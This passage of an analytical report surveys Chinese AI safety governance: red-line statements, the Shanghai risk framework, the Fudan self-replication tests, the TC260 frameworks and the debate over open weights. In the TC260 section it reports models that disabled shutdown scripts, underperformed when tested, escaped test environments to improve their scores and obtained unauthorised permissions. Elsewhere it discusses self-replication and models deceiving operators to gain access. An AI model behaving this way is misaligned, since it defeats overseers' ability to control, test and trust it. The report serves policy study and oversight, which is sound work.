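In September 2025 Yao, Xue and Zhang joined a much larger group in signing the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also signed. The organisations listed with the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (which Zeng directs), the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

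The text they signed calls on governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. It does not list any red lines. The organisers suggest examples separately, and note that these may not reflect every signatory's views. They divide the examples into uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance, and behaviours, such as self-replication.

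Even these red lines include limits on capability, which the organisers classify as limits on behaviour. They define behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", and their replication example would ban developing systems "capable of" copying themselves without permission. They would also ban developing any system that humans could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

Leaving the red lines unspecified made the call easier to sign. A Chinese scientist could support it without publicly endorsing a ban on mass surveillance, for example. But it also left the hardest part of the negotiation to governments. The only specific limit on AI that both Beijing and Washington have confirmed is still the one in their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

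### How the scientists might influence policy

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gives some of these scientists a more official platform. It debuted publicly in Paris in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions that includes Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its main purpose is to represent China in international discussions. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

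A document that CnAISDA presented in Paris shows how scientists' ideas can enter language acceptable to Beijing. It calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for the ability to curb the "operation of dangerous models", a phrase that also appears in the Beijing statement. It also repeats demands from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, such as joint action against terrorists, "extremist forces" and transnational criminals.

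The two language versions differ on the most important technical point. In English, CnAISDA calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, much as in the Venice statement. In Chinese, it calls only for early warning (预警) about such systems, not thresholds. A threshold requires someone to choose a level and measure models against it, whereas a warning could be much less formal.

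CnAISDA's relationship with the state is unclear. Fu said that it was established with government support, and Concordia AI reports that Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at China's main economic planning agency, confirmed this in July 2025. He was the first official to do so publicly. Neither statement establishes which department oversees the association or whether the government must consider its advice.

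Singer and colleagues think the scientists may already be influencing the leadership. They point to the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, where Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But they also think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a role in global discussions. The timing is consistent with the scientists having some influence but doesn't prove it, especially since the leadership has other advisers. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the Politburo at that session, is not on the IDAIS signature lists. Three months after the session, he warned publicly that an AI system in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

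Xi's speeches now include the scientists' broad ideas of human control, early warning and emergency response, but so far they contain no equivalent of the Beijing statement's specific limits on what AI systems may be able to do.

### Doubts about loss of control

Some Chinese experts are sceptical of loss-of-control scenarios because they think these assume an AI system with unlimited resources and permissions. The objection is serious because a model needs computers, which someone has to pay for, and access to accounts and networks, which its operators can refuse or withdraw. An experiment in which a model misbehaves after researchers give it wide access doesn't show that anyone would give it such access in practice.

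The Beijing, Venice and London statements do not answer this objection directly. The Global Call comes closest. It says that AI systems have already behaved deceptively and yet "are being given more autonomy to take actions". On this view, permissions are not a fixed barrier, because people keep extending them. Zheng made a related point at WAIC in 2025, warning that rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

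Deception also weakens the objection, because operators decide what to allow based on what they believe about a system. If it can mislead them about its abilities, they may give it access they would otherwise refuse.

Zeng's argument is about a more distant future. In 2023 remarks quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he said that humans had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. His remarks help explain why he worries about such a system, but not how it would get the resources to act against people.

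Malicious users could provide those resources deliberately. Yao allowed for this in 2024, when he said the destruction could come from "the nature of the computer" or from "bad, malicious, actors". A careful company's limits on its own systems would not constrain a criminal group running an open-weight model on its own machines.

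## How Chinese frameworks turn lines into tests and rules

A red line has little effect until someone decides what counts as crossing it, tests for that and acts on the result. In China, research organisations have mostly been the ones to define and test red lines for the most serious dangers. Regulators can keep a product off the market, but they mostly test for other things.

### Concordia AI as observer and participant

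In the spring of 2024, red lines for AI were mainly the concern of a few scholars. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a survey for Concordia AI, credit the idea to a "small but influential group" in dialogue with foreign experts. Premier Li Qiang had already used the term at Davos that January, two months before the scientists' Beijing statement, when he discussed "red lines" that AI must not cross, to avoid existential risks. The survey does not mention any specific line he named.

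Companies had done little by then. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek had each published details of their safety measures, which covered following human intentions and avoiding toxic content. None reported testing for dangers such as weapons or loss of control. Ant Group, a financial technology company, said nearly 20% of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, but Concordia could not verify this.

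By autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had covered a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model and efforts to curb cyberattacks with Moonshot's Kimi models. It also reported in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

Concordia does not itself divide the lines into capability, behaviour and use lines. Its 2024 survey reduces the five Beijing lines to topics, such as "power seeking" and "deception", so a reader cannot tell which ones limit what a system is able to do.

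Concordia also takes part in the events it describes. It wrote a risk framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, advises on policy and has served as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of a government-backed industry alliance. Zhou and colleagues disclose that Concordia has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but say that none of this work was related to the survey and that no government funds Concordia. Its reports of who published what are easy to check, but its judgement that concern is growing deserves more caution because encouraging that concern is part of its work.

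### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks a risk that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line warns early that a model may be approaching a red line.

The laboratory had set out the yellow line in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper named after the idea that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph. The yellow line works almost the same way as the early-warning thresholds that Yao, Xue and their foreign colleagues had proposed in Venice three months before the paper, so in this case an idea from a scientists' statement did become part of a Chinese testing method.

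Assessors judge how close a model is to a line by considering three things together: the setting where people will use it (the "deployment environment"), who or what might cause the harm (the "threat source") and what the model can contribute to that harm (the "enabling capability").

Biological weapons show how the three combine. Suppose the red line is a model that helps an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the yellow line is a model that can solve laboratory problems as well as a trained virologist. An assessor finds that a new model has crossed the yellow line. If only vetted researchers at a few institutes can use it, an amateur can't easily get access, and the remaining threats are a rogue researcher or a stolen password. If the developer opens the same model to the public, the risk is higher because the amateur becomes a realistic threat, and the assessor has to find out whether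 the model would get that person past the hard steps.

The result puts the model in one of three zones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes green-zone models as suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For red-zone models, the developer should suspend "development and/or deployment". Under that wording, a company could stop offering a model to customers but keep training it.

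The framework's red lines therefore depend on a system's setting as well as its capabilities. This helps to answer the Chinese sceptics who say that loss-of-control scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, since an assessor has to consider what access a system would really have. The drawback is that a verdict applies only to the setting assessed, so a model that is safe inside one company's network needs a new assessment when the company connects it to customers' bank accounts.

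### What the tests found

Shanghai AI Lab's first round of tests covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. It found that no model had crossed a red line, and none had crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, although some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

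The laboratory could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. If developers bore the burden of proof, as the Beijing signatories wanted, that uncertainty alone would be a reason for stronger safeguards.

These results describe models from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Concordia's more current Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform began with models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. It initially covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia built it because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and are rarely verified by outsiders. Occasional independent tests also don't show how risks change over time.

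In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold, but it cannot make a developer withdraw a model over such findings.

Testers closer to the state have moved in the same direction. In 2024 the industry alliance's safety benchmark focused on content and data, and its tests for AI "consciousness" checked whether a model appealed for rights or showed "anti-humanity tendencies". In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, released a broader benchmark. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the benchmark covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous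 fields.

### The Fudan self-replication tests

The best-known Chinese claim that AI has crossed a red line came before the Shanghai framework and Concordia's platform. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models and reported that Meta's made a working, separate copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's did so in 90%. In 2025 the group reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves.

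The main objection is that the researchers gave the models the tools and access they needed, and told them to make the copies. Copying files on a machine the researchers had prepared is also much easier than breaking out of a company's servers, finding a new computer and avoiding detection there.

How much the objection matters depends on whether a line limits capability or behaviour. The Beijing line on self-replication limits capability. The tests are good evidence that some systems could copy themselves, but poor evidence that a system would do so against its operators' wishes, which a line on behaviour would forbid.

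This also helps explain how Shanghai AI Laboratory could report seven months later that no model had crossed its red line for self-replication. Fudan treated a successful copy as enough to cross the line, while under the Shanghai framework the verdict also depends on the setting and the source of the threat. Two Chinese teams can therefore reach opposite verdicts about a "red line" without either making an experimental error.

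### Three versions of the state's framework

TC260's frameworks have the CAC's backing but are much less exact about thresholds. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The framework matched each type of risk with technical and managerial measures.

Version 2.0 followed a year later. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main changes were a finer classification of risks and principles for grading them. Version 2.0 also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory calling this a "major leap". In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang wrote that the framework guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

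TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September, the same day that the foreign ministry rejected an American proposal to slow AI down. The framework makes innovation the top priority. It tells regulators to tolerate some errors and use "sandboxes", in which companies can try out new technology under supervision. But regulators must also "strictly hold the safety bottom line" (严守安全底线) by acting promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival. This bottom line does not specify which systems, if any, developers must not build.

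TC260 describes the danger much more specifically, warning that models may gain permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 recognises that such behaviour casts doubt on safety testing itself, the same worry that led the Beijing scientists to propose a red line on deception.

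TC260's grading scheme partly resembles the Shanghai framework. Both consider the setting and how capable the system is, but the Shanghai assessors also consider who might cause harm, while TC260 considers how widely people use the system. Counting users makes sense for a faulty medical chatbot with 100 million of them. It works less well for an experimental model that only a dozen engineers can access, because the model would score low for scale even if it were the most dangerous system in the country.

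In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledges that China still lacks regular specialist tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. The article also reports a plan to combine companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Spot checks would improve on voluntary reporting, provided that inspectors could see a model before its release.

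### Which decisions an agent may take

China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents call for clear "bottom lines and red lines". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as booking travel or changing files, instead of only answering questions. The guidelines sort decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with authorisation and those it may make on its own.

An inspector could check this behaviour line. If an agent makes a payment that the rules reserve for its user, the breach appears in the transaction record, and nobody has to estimate the model's capabilities. The line also gives "human control" a more definite meaning than the 2023 Initiative did.

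How well the scheme works depends on where developers put the boundaries. A user who has to approve 200 small actions a day will soon stop reading the requests, and an agent with broad authorisation can do a lot of damage without breaking a rule. The scheme also assumes that an agent stays within its permissions, but TC260 warned four months later that some models obtain permissions nobody gave them.

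### What binds companies

The limits on the gravest dangers are mostly in documents that companies are free to ignore.

| Instrument | Legal force | Limits on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Security review and registration of public services |
| Generative AI security standard, 2024 | Guides the security review | Mentions self-replication and weapons but sets no measures for them |
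| Revised Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Binding | No new duties for AI developers |
| TC260 frameworks, 2024–2026 | Not binding | Risk grades and recommended safeguards |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Guidance | Divides decisions between user and agent |
| Shanghai framework, 2025 | Voluntary | Red lines, with suspension as the response |

Zhou and colleagues counted at least 117 generative AI products registered under China's system by spring 2024. The standard behind the reviews sets exact requirements for content: a developer must check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96% must pass. The same document treats deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons as "long-term" risks. The registration system could therefore stop a dangerous model, but its reviewers mostly check for other problems.

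New legislation has not filled the gap. *AI Safety in China #23* describes the 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law as mainly a policy signal and says that Beijing prefers adding AI clauses to existing laws over passing a separate AI law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue more binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

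A voluntary framework can still put pressure on companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has good reason to follow the CAC's advice. But officials have discretion in how they apply a benchmark, so a company cannot know in advance whether they will treat a particular result as a red line.

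In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank also found that most coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, a more immediate problem that is reasonable to fix first.

However, ranking dangers by likelihood is close to the opposite of bottom-line thinking, which starts from the worst case. The estimate may also be out of date, since less than a year later TC260 cited reports of models that resisted shutdown and broke into outside systems. Those incidents fall far short of a catastrophe, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as unlikely.

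### Open weights

Open-weight release is the hardest case for all of these schemes. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) no longer controls the setting in which the model is used or knows who the users are. Of the three things that the Shanghai assessors consider, the developer can control only the model's capability, and only before publication.

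TC260 acknowledges that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. But it also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them and users cannot adjust their rules. It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk too, since they can cut off chips and software. A model that a government can run on its own machines gives it some protection against being cut off.

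*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives further reasons why China supports releasing them. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, and open release lets programmers worldwide improve the developers' models and helps Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which had beaten every rival in blind tests of one kind of coding.

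A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computers to deploy them on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States already has better models. This is a fair point about hostile states but less reassuring about criminals, since someone planning a single attack needs only one copy and could rent the hardware to run it.

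Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. Huang Li has proposed a "negative list" that would bar developers from publishing any model weights that could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons. This is the closest of these proposals to a capability line, because it depends on what the model could do. But it would restrict only publication, so a company could still build the model and sell access to it.

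Chen Bing of Nankai University prefers a three-tier system. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed.

State media have described the limits in version 3.0 as red lines too, but for users. In an interview by the state broadcaster CCTV, republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said the framework lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open-source models. These limits are difficult to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model at home, especially if they live abroad.

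Officials, and not only academics, have begun to consider stricter controls on release. Cheung and Wang report that the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and that officials suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. By late October China had new export controls on AI, though Concordia AI judged that they would not end open-weight release.

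Export controls and safety limits can affect the same model for different reasons. A rule that kept China's best models at home would protect Chinese know-how and deny the models to foreign criminals, but criminals in China could still misuse them. A safety limit would have to apply inside the country as well.
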